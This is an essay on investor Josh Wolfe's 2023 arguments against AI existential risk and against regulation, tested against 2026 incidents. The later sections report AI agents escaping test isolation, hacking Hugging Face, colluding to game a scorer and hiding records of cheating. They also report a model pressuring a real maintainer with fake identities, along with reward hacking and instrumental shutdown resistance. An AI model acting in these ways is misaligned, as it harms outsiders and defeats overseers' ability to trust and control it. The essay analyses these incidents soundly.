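# Josh Wolfe on AI doom and existential risk

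## Josh Wolfe and the dispute over AI doom in 2023

Josh Wolfe is an American venture capitalist who doubts that artificial intelligence threatens human survival. In 2000 he co-founded Lux Capital, a New York firm that invests in young science and technology companies, and he is still a managing partner there. His fullest known statement on the subject is a podcast that Lux released on 1 December 2023, near the end of a year in which researchers, company heads and governments argued publicly about whether AI could wipe out humanity. Wolfe disagreed both with people who feared that outcome and with people who wanted AI built at full speed. Lux called its position between the two "techno-pragmatism".

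### An investor in science companies

Wolfe grew up in Coney Island, Brooklyn, in a two-bedroom apartment with his mother, a schoolteacher, and two grandparents. In high school he did laboratory research on HIV and noticed that his mentor made thousands of dollars trading while the experiments ran. He earned an economics degree at Cornell, worked in banking, and started Lux as the internet bubble was bursting. In an interview with Praying for Exits from about 2023, in *Conversations*, he credited much of the firm's survival to luck, above all meeting Bill Conway, a co-founder of the Carlyle Group, who became its first outside backer.

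Lux made its name with an investment in nuclear waste. While better-known investors were talking about solar power and biofuels, Wolfe looked at nuclear energy because nobody was discussing it. He concluded that the common fear of nuclear plants was mistaken and that the real unsolved problem was the waste. Lux found no company to fund, so it created one, Kurion, which later helped clean up after the 2011 Fukushima disaster. The French company Veolia bought Kurion in 2016 for nearly $400 million, 34 times what Lux had invested, according to the biography attached to the *Lux Q3 2023 Report*, Lux Capital's quarterly letter to its investors.

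Wolfe describes himself as an optimist about science and a cynic about people. He told Praying for Exits that science and technology "have no agency or intentions", and that human nature stays the same, drives progress and causes most of the trouble.

Wolfe's firm, Lux Capital, had invested in AI well before the podcast. Its best-known AI holding is Hugging Face, which runs an online library of open models that anyone can download and run. Closed models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, are available only through the companies that own them. Lux led a $100 million investment in Hugging Face in May 2022, at a reported valuation of $2 billion. The library then held more than 100,000 models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Hugging Face raises $100M in funding at $2B valuation* (2022), and it had passed 500,000 by the time of Lux Capital's *Lux Q4 2023 Report*. The report also lists stakes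 in Runway, Together AI, the Tokyo laboratory Sakana AI and Evolutionary Scale, a maker of AI models for biology that Lux helped spin out of Meta. In April 2023 Lux raised what was then its largest fund, and Wolfe told Fortune (2023) that he planned to invest part of it in AI, particularly in biology and drug discovery.

Two other holdings use AI in the physical world. Lux was one of the first investors in Anduril, a weapons maker, according to Bloomberg's *Lux Capital Raises $1.5 billion for Its Largest Ever Fund* (2026). Anduril's products include drones, missile engines and radar systems, and investors valued it at $61 billion in May 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anduril doubles valuation to $61B in new $5B funding round* (2026). Physical Intelligence writes AI software that lets robots handle everyday physical tasks. Its founders started it in 2024, so it was not among Wolfe's interests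 at the time of the podcast. By October 2026, Lux was in talks to co-lead an investment of at least $1 billion that would value the company, which had no revenue yet, at about $20 billion, according to Dina's *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (2026).

### The argument for AI doom

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. "Doomer" is a mostly disparaging name for someone who thinks AI is likely to cause such a catastrophe. Wolfe does not use the word on the podcast. The reasoning behind the fear is older than ChatGPT. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out a version of it in a 2014 book.

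The argument for AI doom starts with how capable AI could become. Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work people can. There is no obvious reason AI would stop at human ability, and a system that could do AI research might help build a stronger successor.

Engineers train a modern AI system by repeatedly adjusting it to produce more of the outputs that score well, rather than writing out its goals line by line. The trained system may pursue something close to what they wanted but not the same, and nobody may notice the difference while the system is weak or under test.

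Such a mismatch could be dangerous even in a machine with no malice or desire for power. Money, computing power and influence help with almost any goal, and a machine can't pursue its goal if someone switches it off. A capable system with a mistaken goal would therefore have reason to gather resources and resist shutdown. If it also outmatched the people overseeing it, they might be unable to stop it, and they would then have no second chance to get its goal right.

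A critic of this argument can accept that machines will outdo people but deny that training will give them dangerous goals, or accept both claims but expect people to catch the dangerous goals in time. Wolfe mainly disputes the claim about goals, arguing that machines have no desire to dominate.

Danny Crichton, Wolfe's colleague and the podcast's host, gave him a much shorter version of the argument, in which AGI is getting closer and could at some point take over the planet, so people must stop before they reach it. Crichton left out how a machine might come to have the wrong goals and why it would resist correction. Wolfe was replying more to the argument's conclusion than to its steps.

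### The events of late 2023

Fear of AI doom had become a public cause by the spring of 2023. In March, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many who wanted to slow AI development appealed to the precautionary principle, which says that people should hold off on a possibly catastrophic activity until someone shows it is safe enough.

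The opposing camp was called effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement prominent online from 2023. Its followers want to develop technology, above all AI, as fast as possible. In October 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen published the best-known statement of this view, "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", in which he listed both "existential risk" and the precautionary principle among the enemies of progress.

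Governments acted within weeks of the manifesto. On 30 October, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to share safety-test results with the federal government. Two days later, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, issued the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. It acknowledged that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. EU negotiators were still settling the terms of the AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, and reached a deal about a week after the podcast came out. It was Crichton who brought up these measures and the manifesto.

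The upheaval at OpenAI was the event freshest in both men's minds. On Friday, 17 November, the company's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying a review had found him "not consistently candid in his communications" with the directors (O'Brien, 2023). He had his job back four days later, according to Deliso (2024) in *Sam Altman to remain as CEO of OpenAI, rejoin board*.

Crichton presented the episode as perhaps the greatest example of the clash between AI's promise and its peril, with directors who feared for humanity on one side and believers in AGI's benefits on the other. That reading was common at the time, but later evidence counts against it. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, which concluded that the old board dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety or the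 pace of development. Altman was running OpenAI again by then, so the summary does not settle the matter, but the affair is weak evidence that fear of extinction had split the board.

### The podcast and the letter behind it

The podcast, *Techno-Pragmatism* (2023), is a 31-minute episode of Lux's own program, *Securities*, released on 1 December. In it, Wolfe mentions that Elon Musk had spoken "just yesterday" with the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin at the DealBook conference. Musk appeared there on 29 November, so the episode was recorded on the 30th, nine days after Altman's return.

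Wolfe's words come from the transcript that accompanies Lux Capital's *Techno-Pragmatism*, and Lux warns there that nobody has verified the transcript. It contains errors, such as "Lox" for Lux and "Leo Wilson" for the biologist E. O. Wilson. Some passages can be checked against the quarterly letter, which Wolfe paraphrased in his opening, at times almost word for word. For example, the transcript has him praising a "restraining inhibitory focus", but the letter has "forces", which makes better sense. His remarks about AI takeover can't be checked this way because the letter doesn't discuss that subject.

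The letter, which Wolfe signed, covers the third quarter of 2023, though he finished it in November, after the office-rental company WeWork filed for bankruptcy. Its theme is "instrumental objectivity", by which he means trusting measurement over the picture of the world people get from news and social media. Most of it concerns interest rates, war, the start-up market and the companies Lux owns. Wolfe discusses AI as an investment and as a source of convincing fakes, but he doesn't mention AGI or e/acc.

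### Neither apocalypse nor utopia

Wolfe writes in the letter that "the future is a destination", with apocalypse and utopia as its opposite extremes. He argues that people who rush toward apocalypse end in resignation, which opens the way to strongmen and the ruin of institutions. He calls utopia "utterly unrealistic", a fantasy of biodomes and flying cars. People will not cure every disease or live forever, he writes, and technology that spreads without restraint "is no panacea". He says progress depends on restraint, which comes from criticism and from finding and fixing mistakes through argument, testing and competition.

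On the podcast he applied the same scheme to the dispute over AI. He placed people who drive at full speed and shame anyone in their way at one end, and people who cite the precautionary principle and want the brakes on at the other. He said that neither approach is practical and that "both are absurd." He compared the restraint he favored to a seatbelt and mirrors, which let a driver proceed with care. He added that the controls he had in mind were "not of regulation", a qualification missing from the letter's version of the passage.

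The two extremes in Wolfe's letter are a poor fit for the 2023 dispute over AI doom. Its pessimists are people driven to despair by headlines. A researcher who asks for a pause in AI training because the technology might kill everyone has not despaired, since the request makes sense only if disaster is avoidable. Wolfe's warning about nihilism therefore doesn't apply to most of the people who were lobbying for caution. Favoring a middle course also doesn't imply any particular estimate of the risk. Someone could reject both a headlong rush and a general halt and still put the chance of catastrophe at one percent or at thirty.

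He criticizes the utopians in more detail, partly as an investor. In the letter he blames years of low interest rates for a "frenzy of speculative ventures" and treats WeWork as the emblem of the period. On the podcast he said that founders could bluff about the present while money was cheap, and that more expensive capital would force them to show that their machines worked. A quarter later, Lux Capital summarized the letter as an antidote to "unfettered futurism" and did not mention fear of AI.

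Wolfe did not claim to know how things would turn out. When Sorkin asked Musk whether the genie was out of the bottle, Musk answered that its head was peeking out. Wolfe thought this was a good way to hedge, "because nobody knows."

### Why e/acc attracted people

Crichton noted that many people in Silicon Valley had added "e/acc" to their online names but that he and Wolfe had not, and he asked why they were both somewhat skeptical of the movement's most extreme forms. Wolfe answered mainly by explaining the movement's appeal.

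Wolfe traced it to a wish for optimism in a culture whose science fiction is mostly dystopian, and to a backlash against growing calls for regulation. He agreed with the backlash, as Lux did not want governments to regulate AI systems. He also cited rivalry between states and the concern that China or Russia may get ahead if Americans hold back. He sympathized with that concern too. He credited superior defense technology and the space race with helping to bankrupt the Soviet Union, and said that Lux wanted to see more of the same. Finally, he mentioned party politics, since centrists, libertarians and people on the right were reacting against a left that they associated with slower growth and bigger government.

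The last attraction Wolfe named was social. People who declare their support for e/acc online join a tribe and signal that they are "backable", meaning that investors might fund them. Wolfe is one of the investors they would be signaling to, and he did not sound impressed.

Wolfe disagreed with the accelerationists about what to work on first. He placed e/acc close to Musk's program of settling other planets, and said much remained to be done on Earth, including curing Alzheimer's disease, cancer and heart disease, exploring the oceans, growing abundant food, and repairing voting systems and public trust. He also accepted limits on speed that a strict accelerationist would resent. He said a laboratory can use machine learning to infer whether a drug works, but must still put the drug through clinical trials "because there's a regulatory apparatus." He mentioned that apparatus as a fact of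 the business and did not call for its removal.

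## November 2023: why Wolfe doubted that machines would take over

Wolfe answered the fear of an AI takeover in only a few paragraphs of Lux Capital's transcript, and he borrowed most of his answer from others. He said he was "at the moment currently in the Yann LeCun camp". LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI. Wolfe put Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, in the opposing camp with other "peril prognosticators".

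### Denial, not domination

Wolfe said that people like to rule over one another and chase money, status and applause at one another's expense. Machines, he said, "don't necessarily want to do that". He then decided that this was too weak and added, "We program them to decide what incentives they're seeking." He concluded that machines have no desire to dominate people or other machines, and that those who fear a takeover are attributing a human trait to them.

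This argument rests on two independent claims. The first is that intelligence does not come with a wish to rule, and the second is that people decide what a machine pursues.

Wolfe thought machines might refuse people's requests, which he called "denial, not domination". His example was ChatGPT telling a user that it can't answer a question, which he likened to the computer HAL's line in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, "Sorry Dave, I can't do that". He said a closed system with no competitors would be "a danger to humanity". Moments later he described being locked out of such a system as a "Kafkaesque nuisance, not a global existential one", and he did not reconcile the two descriptions.

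HAL is an awkward example for Wolfe because it resists being shut down, which is the behavior that worries the people he was disagreeing with. In the film, it refuses to open the spacecraft's doors because it has learned that the astronauts plan to disconnect it, and it kills most of the crew to protect its mission.

His remedy was "letting a thousand other flowers bloom". If ChatGPT refuses a request, the user can try Anthropic's model and then Elon Musk's chatbot, Grok, which Wolfe expected would "almost definitely say yes". He praised Hugging Face and Meta's Llama models as open alternatives, but he put more weight on having many competing systems than on openness alone. He did not mention on the episode that Lux had invested in Hugging Face. Listeners had reason to want to know about the investment, though it doesn't make his argument wrong.

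### LeCun's version

LeCun had made the case at greater length in 2019 in *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, a Scientific American essay he wrote with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They argued that AI never had to evolve, so it never acquired the survival instinct that leads to an impulse to dominate others. Intelligence helped our ancestors survive, dominate and reproduce, so it is easy to assume that intelligence and the drive to dominate go together. Turing Post's *Tony Zador and Yann LeCun on possibility of AI enslaving the world* quotes the central sentence: "Intelligence does not provide the goal itself, merely the means to achieve it."

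He later offered evidence from human society. "Intelligence has nothing to do with a desire to dominate," he told the Financial Times, according to Business Insider, and he gave Albert Einstein as an example of someone intelligent who lacked that desire. In a social media post reported by The Decoder, he observed that the smartest person in a company doesn't automatically become the boss. He wrote that an urge to dominate, which is stronger in some people than in others, pushes people up a hierarchy. Wolfe made a similar argument on the podcast.

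LeCun is right that a system can be intelligent without being ambitious, but many of his opponents agree. Nick Bostrom, for example, holds that a system with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. This worries Bostrom because it means intelligence alone won't make a very capable machine benevolent.

LeCun does not assume that machines will stay weak. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation published early that year, he said there was "no question in my mind" that machines would eventually match people in every domain. He also said that current systems don't come close to animals or people, at least in understanding the physical world and in planning. Both judgments are about ability, so they don't change his 2023 argument about motives.

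### A reason to avoid being switched off

The standard reply to LeCun is that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to gather resources and resist shutdown, which is a step in the argument for AI doom. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this point in a 2008 paper, "The Basic AI Drives", and added that designers could specifically prevent it. Bostrom later developed the idea under the name "instrumental convergence". *Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans*, a response to LeCun's post, makes a similar point about animals, which often dominate others to get mates or food.

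An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose an agent earns one point for each of 100 tasks and always picks the action with the highest expected score. It has learned that its operators may switch it off after task 50, with a probability of 50 percent. If the agent allows this, its expected score is

0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 100 = 75 points.

If the agent can disable the switch, it expects all 100 points, so disabling the switch is worth 25 points to it even though it doesn't fear death or want to rule anyone.

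The designers could change the result by penalizing the agent for touching the switch. If the agent was certain to be caught, a penalty of more than 25 points would deter it. If it had an even chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed 50. The designers could also credit the agent with the 50 points it loses in a shutdown, so that it would have no reason to prefer either outcome. Each fix requires the designers to foresee the problem and build in a rule that a capable agent can't get around.

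LeCun gave a similar answer in a 2019 online debate, when the discussion turned to an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who likes to say that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. LeCun replied that the robot's reason to survive ends once it has delivered the coffee. He added that only very foolish engineers would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal with no safeguards and no way to add more. He thus conceded that an unfinished task can give a machine a reason to resist being switched off. The disagreement is then about whether engineers will get the safeguards right, and showing that machines lack ambition does not settle it. Operators also can't assume that the off switch will always work. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, Russell objected that people who count on it talk "as if superintelligent machines are too stupid to think of that possibility".

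The agent in the example can foresee the shutdown, prevent it and calculate consistently, but a real AI system may have none of these abilities. Disabling one switch is also far less than taking over the planet. The reply shows that a machine could resist people without wanting to dominate them, but not that any particular machine will.

### Choosing rewards and getting behavior

The claim that "we program them" is true of the rewards, but a system's behavior comes from training. LeCun himself told Manyika that there are always requests unlike anything in the training data, and that a system that seemed smart can suddenly look "totally stupid" when it gets one. He was talking about competence, but a system's conduct can also fail on such requests.

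In a well-known case from about a decade ago, an agent in a boat-racing game earned points for hitting targets along the course. It learned to circle back and hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting the reward in a way its designers did not intend.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a more serious version. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models, most of them on an internal research model, broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to that model and found that complicated forms of cheating had become more common as training went on. Agents searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and the training then reinforced this behavior. OpenAI's engineers had chosen the rewards, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks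 before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported that the reinforcement may have been inadvertent.

LeCun wants to replace current methods with a design in which a built-in component determines what the machine tries to achieve and avoid. Wolfe's claim would fit such a machine better than it fits today's models. But *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* argues that the design would be safely controllable only if someone solved a hard technical problem in that component.

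### Two incidents in July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, tested seven models that month on a hacking challenge inside a simulated network. It deliberately gave them internet access and turned off the developers' filters against malicious hacking, so the conditions were looser than those the public gets. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes 17 of those actions to its Claude Mythos 5, in nine of the model's 43 runs. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

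Nobody had instructed the agent either to deceive anyone or to avoid doing so. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the challenge look impossible to solve within the rules, but the agent also misbehaved in runs where it had everything it needed. UK AISI concluded that it misbehaved to complete its task.

Mythos 5 had called its targets "personas", so it may have taken them for characters in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in October by replaying the situation in a simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. The more they added, the more often the model said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. But even with all 16, it continued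 attacking in every sample. After they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Järviniemi and colleagues found evidence of what they call motivated reasoning, in which a model reaches a convenient conclusion by a bad inference. For example, Mythos 5 often took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. Six of the seven models in this experiment, including two from OpenAI, frequently attacked in situations where they also stated that attacking would do harm. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, perhaps partly because it more often suspected it was being tested.

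In the OpenAI incident, the agents had to break out of their isolation before they could reach anyone. OpenAI was giving them a very hard hacking test, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. They got onto the internet, broke into Hugging Face's systems and obtained credentials and some private data. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data, and Hugging Face found no sign of changes to its public models or datasets.

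Two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board to help one another cheat and that 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason was to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. They didn't need to, because they already had answers that OpenAI's scorer would have accepted.

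Wolfe could fairly say that none of this looks like a lust for power. Greenblatt reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, even while they tampered with records of their cheating. They also recruited "sacrificial" agents, which ended their own runs early so that the others could learn about the scorer. That is hard to reconcile with a survival instinct, and it supports LeCun. One would also expect it from Omohundro's argument, in which staying switched on matters only as far as it serves the goal.

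Other behavior fits Omohundro's argument better than Wolfe's. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access, credentials and other things that might be useful to the group. Neither OpenAI's account nor UK AISI's describes an agent trying to prevent people from switching it off. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the Mythos 5 incident, and three earlier Anthropic incidents, partly to a "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task", which a model can have without any desire to rule.

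Both incidents happened in tests with weakened protections and are little evidence of how often such things would happen in ordinary use. When OpenAI later reran its test with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, blamed the failures on poor supervision: "You just don't test without monitoring," he said in Scientific American. These are good reasons to doubt that a takeover is near, but they are unrelated to Wolfe's, which was that machines lack the motive.

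### What competition can fix

The break-in at Hugging Face also led to the kind of denial Wolfe had warned about. The company wanted AI help in investigating the attack, but the safety filters on commercial models could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the company turned to GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and used it to reconstruct a timeline of about 17,600 events. Because the model ran on Hugging Face's own machines, the stolen credentials in the logs never left the company. Wolfe's remedy worked much as he had described it, and in an emergency, when a refusal was more than a nuisance. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a program for trusted cyber defenders, so a closed company can also reduce wrongful refusals by checking who its users are.

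Competition protects people much less when someone else is running the system that threatens them. The maintainer whom Mythos 5 targeted had no part in the test, and switching to another company's model would not have protected them. Another company's model might also have the same fault. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* that OpenAI's newer model attempted complete attacks of this kind in simulation more often than two of its predecessors did.

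Wolfe's broader reason for wanting many systems was that rivals and critics expose one another's mistakes. Outside criticism did help in 2026, but it came from a government institute and from nonprofits that OpenAI had allowed to read its agents' transcripts, not from rival products.

Companies also deliberately train their models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with hacking and other crimes or with making a pathogen. If a user can always find another model that will comply, these safeguards are only as strong as the most permissive model available. Wolfe presented Grok's compliance as good news, which it is for a user with a harmless question, but he offered no way to distinguish that user from a dangerous one.

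Crichton came close to this objection on the podcast. He described a novel, *The Wizard of the Kremlin*, which suggests that people should fear robots because they never rebel, so a dictator's machines would carry out any order. Wolfe agreed that systems should rebel, but "not in the sense of they are refusing to do what you're saying". He meant they should correct errors, as a spelling checker does. During the attack on Hugging Face, some of OpenAI's agents did refuse. One reasoned "clearly unethical. We won't" after reading on the message board that others were breaking into the company's servers.

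## November 2023: Wolfe's case against precaution and government regulation

An obvious drawback of open models is that a would-be murderer can download them too, as Crichton pointed out on the podcast. He asked Wolfe to imagine someone who downloads Ebola, prints it on a home "bioprinter" and starts an epidemic, a scenario he said was going around Washington. He then asked how anyone could prevent that without controlling what each model will talk about. Crichton himself thought the information was already so common that the solution had to come from somewhere else.

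Wolfe replied that such an attack was "a low probability, super high consequence event". If someone is about to unlock a virus, he said, other people need to be able to unlock the vaccine, and he expected nonprofits, foundations, start-ups and perhaps international programs to work on it. He argued that applying the precautionary principle to such a rare case would stifle work on cancer, Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, and that one of the patients who died waiting might have become a brilliant cancer researcher. He did not say whether anyone should limit what models tell people about pathogens, which was Crichton's question.

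### The chance of an AI-assisted attack

Wolfe gave no evidence that the probability is low, but a later experiment is relevant. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, in which 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had access to an equipped laboratory in Massachusetts for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The participants had to work out for themselves how to grow human cells, assemble DNA and produce a harmless virus, tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence.

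Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but the difference was just short of statistical significance. The AI group also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range ran from a modest reduction to a 2.6-fold increase. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

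This weakly supports Wolfe, and only for beginners using mid-2025 models. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. They did not test trained biologists, who are better at spotting a wrong answer, and AI models have improved greatly since then. However, the trial gave participants a laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find.

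Developers' recent assessments are less reassuring than the trial. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the company's threshold for chemical and biological weapons that already exist. In November, the company judged that its newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability beforehand. According to *AI fears hasten calls for regulation* (Gonzalez, 2026), Anthropic has also acknowledged that "threat actors" used its models to try to develop bioweapons. These attempts mean that people like the one Crichton imagined exist, though not that any of them succeeded.

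### A vaccine in days

Wolfe's evidence that defenders can keep up was the COVID-19 vaccine. He said the fastest earlier vaccine, for Ebola, had taken around five years, while the one for COVID took weeks or "days arguably", although mass distribution took longer. (The mumps vaccine of the 1960s, at about four years, is the more usual record holder.)

He was right about the design. Chinese scientists released the virus's genome around 11 January 2020, and Moderna settled on its vaccine's sequence two days later. Testing took much longer. Britain became the first country to authorize a fully tested mRNA vaccine, Pfizer and BioNTech's, on 2 December, almost eleven months after the genome's release. The United States did not open vaccination to all adults until April 2021, and by then the reported worldwide death toll had passed three million.

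AI may well speed up design, but that was already the shortest stage. To protect people from a fast-moving epidemic, defenders would also need quicker trials, spare factories and a way to reach billions of people. Even the design depended on earlier work. Lux Capital itself has credited the vaccine to thousands of scientists and clinicians who built on Katalin Karikó's research into messenger RNA. Such groundwork might not exist for an engineered virus.

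Wolfe said he was very optimistic that "whatever threat is identified, we will have a counter-solution". HIV, which he had studied in high school, is a counterexample. Scientists identified it in 1983, and forty years later they had drugs that controlled it but no vaccine. His argument also assumes that defenders know what is coming, but an attacker can prepare in secret. The physicist David Deutsch, an optimist about knowledge whose ideas resemble Wolfe's, describes this difficulty in *The Bright Side*. When people try to improve things and fail, he writes, it is always because they "did not know enough, in time".

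### Rare catastrophes and delayed cures

Wolfe's last point, that caution also causes deaths, is his strongest. He did not give the numbers needed to judge whether it justifies rejecting precaution. The figures below are invented and show only how the comparison works.

Suppose that unrestricted research carries a 0.1% chance each year of a catastrophe. Multiplying the chance by the number of deaths gives the expected deaths, meaning the average over many years, most of them uneventful:

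0.001 × 100 million = 100,000 expected deaths a year

0.001 × 8 billion = 8 million expected deaths a year

Now suppose that the same research would produce a cure that saves 500,000 lives a year, and that a restriction would remove the danger completely. Over twenty years, the totals are roughly these:

| Deaths in the catastrophe | Expected deaths prevented by the restriction | Lives lost if the cure never comes | Lives lost if the cure comes two years late |
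|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2 million | 10 million | 1 million |
| 8 billion | 160 million | 10 million | 1 million |

For the smaller catastrophe, Wolfe is right only if the restriction prevents the cure permanently rather than delaying it. For the larger one, he is wrong in both cases. The result also depends on the other assumptions. If the restriction removed only a tenth of the danger, it would prevent 200,000 expected deaths in the smaller catastrophe, and even a two-year delay to the cure would cause more deaths than that. If the yearly chance of catastrophe were a thousand times lower, Wolfe would be right in every case.

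The table includes only people alive today. Someone who also values the generations that extinction would prevent will give the larger catastrophe even more weight. Wolfe fairly points out, with his example of a future cancer researcher, that saved lives lead to further discoveries, but an epidemic would also kill future researchers.

Wolfe also argued as if precaution slowed medical research in general. Crichton had asked about something narrower, and narrow rules can impose little burden. For example, requiring companies that sell custom-made DNA to check their orders for dangerous sequences would hardly slow the search for an Alzheimer's drug.

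Deutsch would reject the whole calculation. In a talk summarized in *David Deutsch on How To Think About The Future*, he argued that expected-utility reasoning can't be applied to the future because people don't know the possible outcomes or the options they will have. If Wolfe accepted that objection, he could no longer call an attack improbable.

### Error correction

Wolfe's alternative to precaution is error correction. He thinks progress comes from finding and fixing mistakes. He said on the podcast that this needs competition and open systems, because dictators and closed organizations suppress the critics who would find their mistakes. In the letter, Lux Capital cites Hugging Face as an example, since researchers worldwide can inspect and correct the models there.

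The idea has a philosophical history, although Wolfe does not mention it in either place. Karl Popper argued that knowledge grows through bold guesses and attempts to refute them. He compared this to evolution, in which imperfect organisms develop through trial and error, according to a letter in The New York Review of Books. Deutsch built on Popper in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), and Wolfe's phrase "conjecture and criticism" is typical of both. The book also contains a close parallel to Wolfe's two extremes. Bizcommunity explains that Deutsch contrasts blind optimism, proceeding as though nothing bad will happen, with blind pessimism, his name for the precautionary principle.

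Error correction describes science well, but it doesn't imply that governments should stay out. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper wanted state institutions to protect the economically weak from the strong, and he favored gradual reforms because people can see what goes wrong and reverse them. Drug regulation is an example of error correction by law. In 1962, Congress first required American drug companies to prove that a new drug worked. The clinical trials that companies must now run are organized criticism of their claims.

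Trial and error also requires that people can still make corrections after the error. Where they can't, the checking has to come first.

### Self-regulation and its limits

Wolfe said that checks on AI "should be self-regulation", with companies "basically doing the right thing". He compared AI to internet search and software, which he had not wanted regulated either. He argued that by the time the Justice Department goes after a dominant company, there is already "a competitor waiting in the wings".

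History supports that last claim fairly well. The department sued Microsoft in 1998, the year Google was founded, and sued Google two years before ChatGPT came out. But the claim is about monopoly, and competition does little to protect outsiders such as the maintainer whom Mythos 5 targeted. American oil companies competed for decades while all of them sold leaded gasoline, and it took federal rules to remove the lead. AI companies likewise don't bear all the harm from an accident that hurts outsiders, and a company that spends months on safety may fall behind one that doesn't.

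Some people in the industry now say this themselves. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI development and wrote that commercial incentives could drive "a race to the bottom". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed about the race but objected to letting the industry police itself, noting that Anthropic was winning. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, also wanted regulation but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

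The best argument on Wolfe's side is that it is too early to regulate AI. Crichton said on the podcast that it was too early to know how people would use AI or what effects it would have. Dean Ball, a policy analyst interviewed by Wiblin, argues that early rules are hard to undo and could cause the outcomes they were meant to prevent. He prefers technical defenses and private governance. Even so, Ball, who opposed California's first major AI safety bill, SB 1047, now supports its successor, SB 53, which mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. These requirements make criticism easier and leave companies free to decide how to build their models, so someone who believes in error correction has little reason to oppose them.

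### The law at the end of 2026

Europe has moved furthest from Wolfe's preference. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). Reuters reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after agents escaped from both companies' tests and hacked outside systems. Some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers those incidents, so the law may not apply to them.

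The United States has no comparable federal law. Kahn reported in September that President Trump was resisting calls for a slowdown (*Push for AI regulation mounts*, 2026). Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable when their models unintentionally harm third parties, which would give them a financial reason to prevent such harm.

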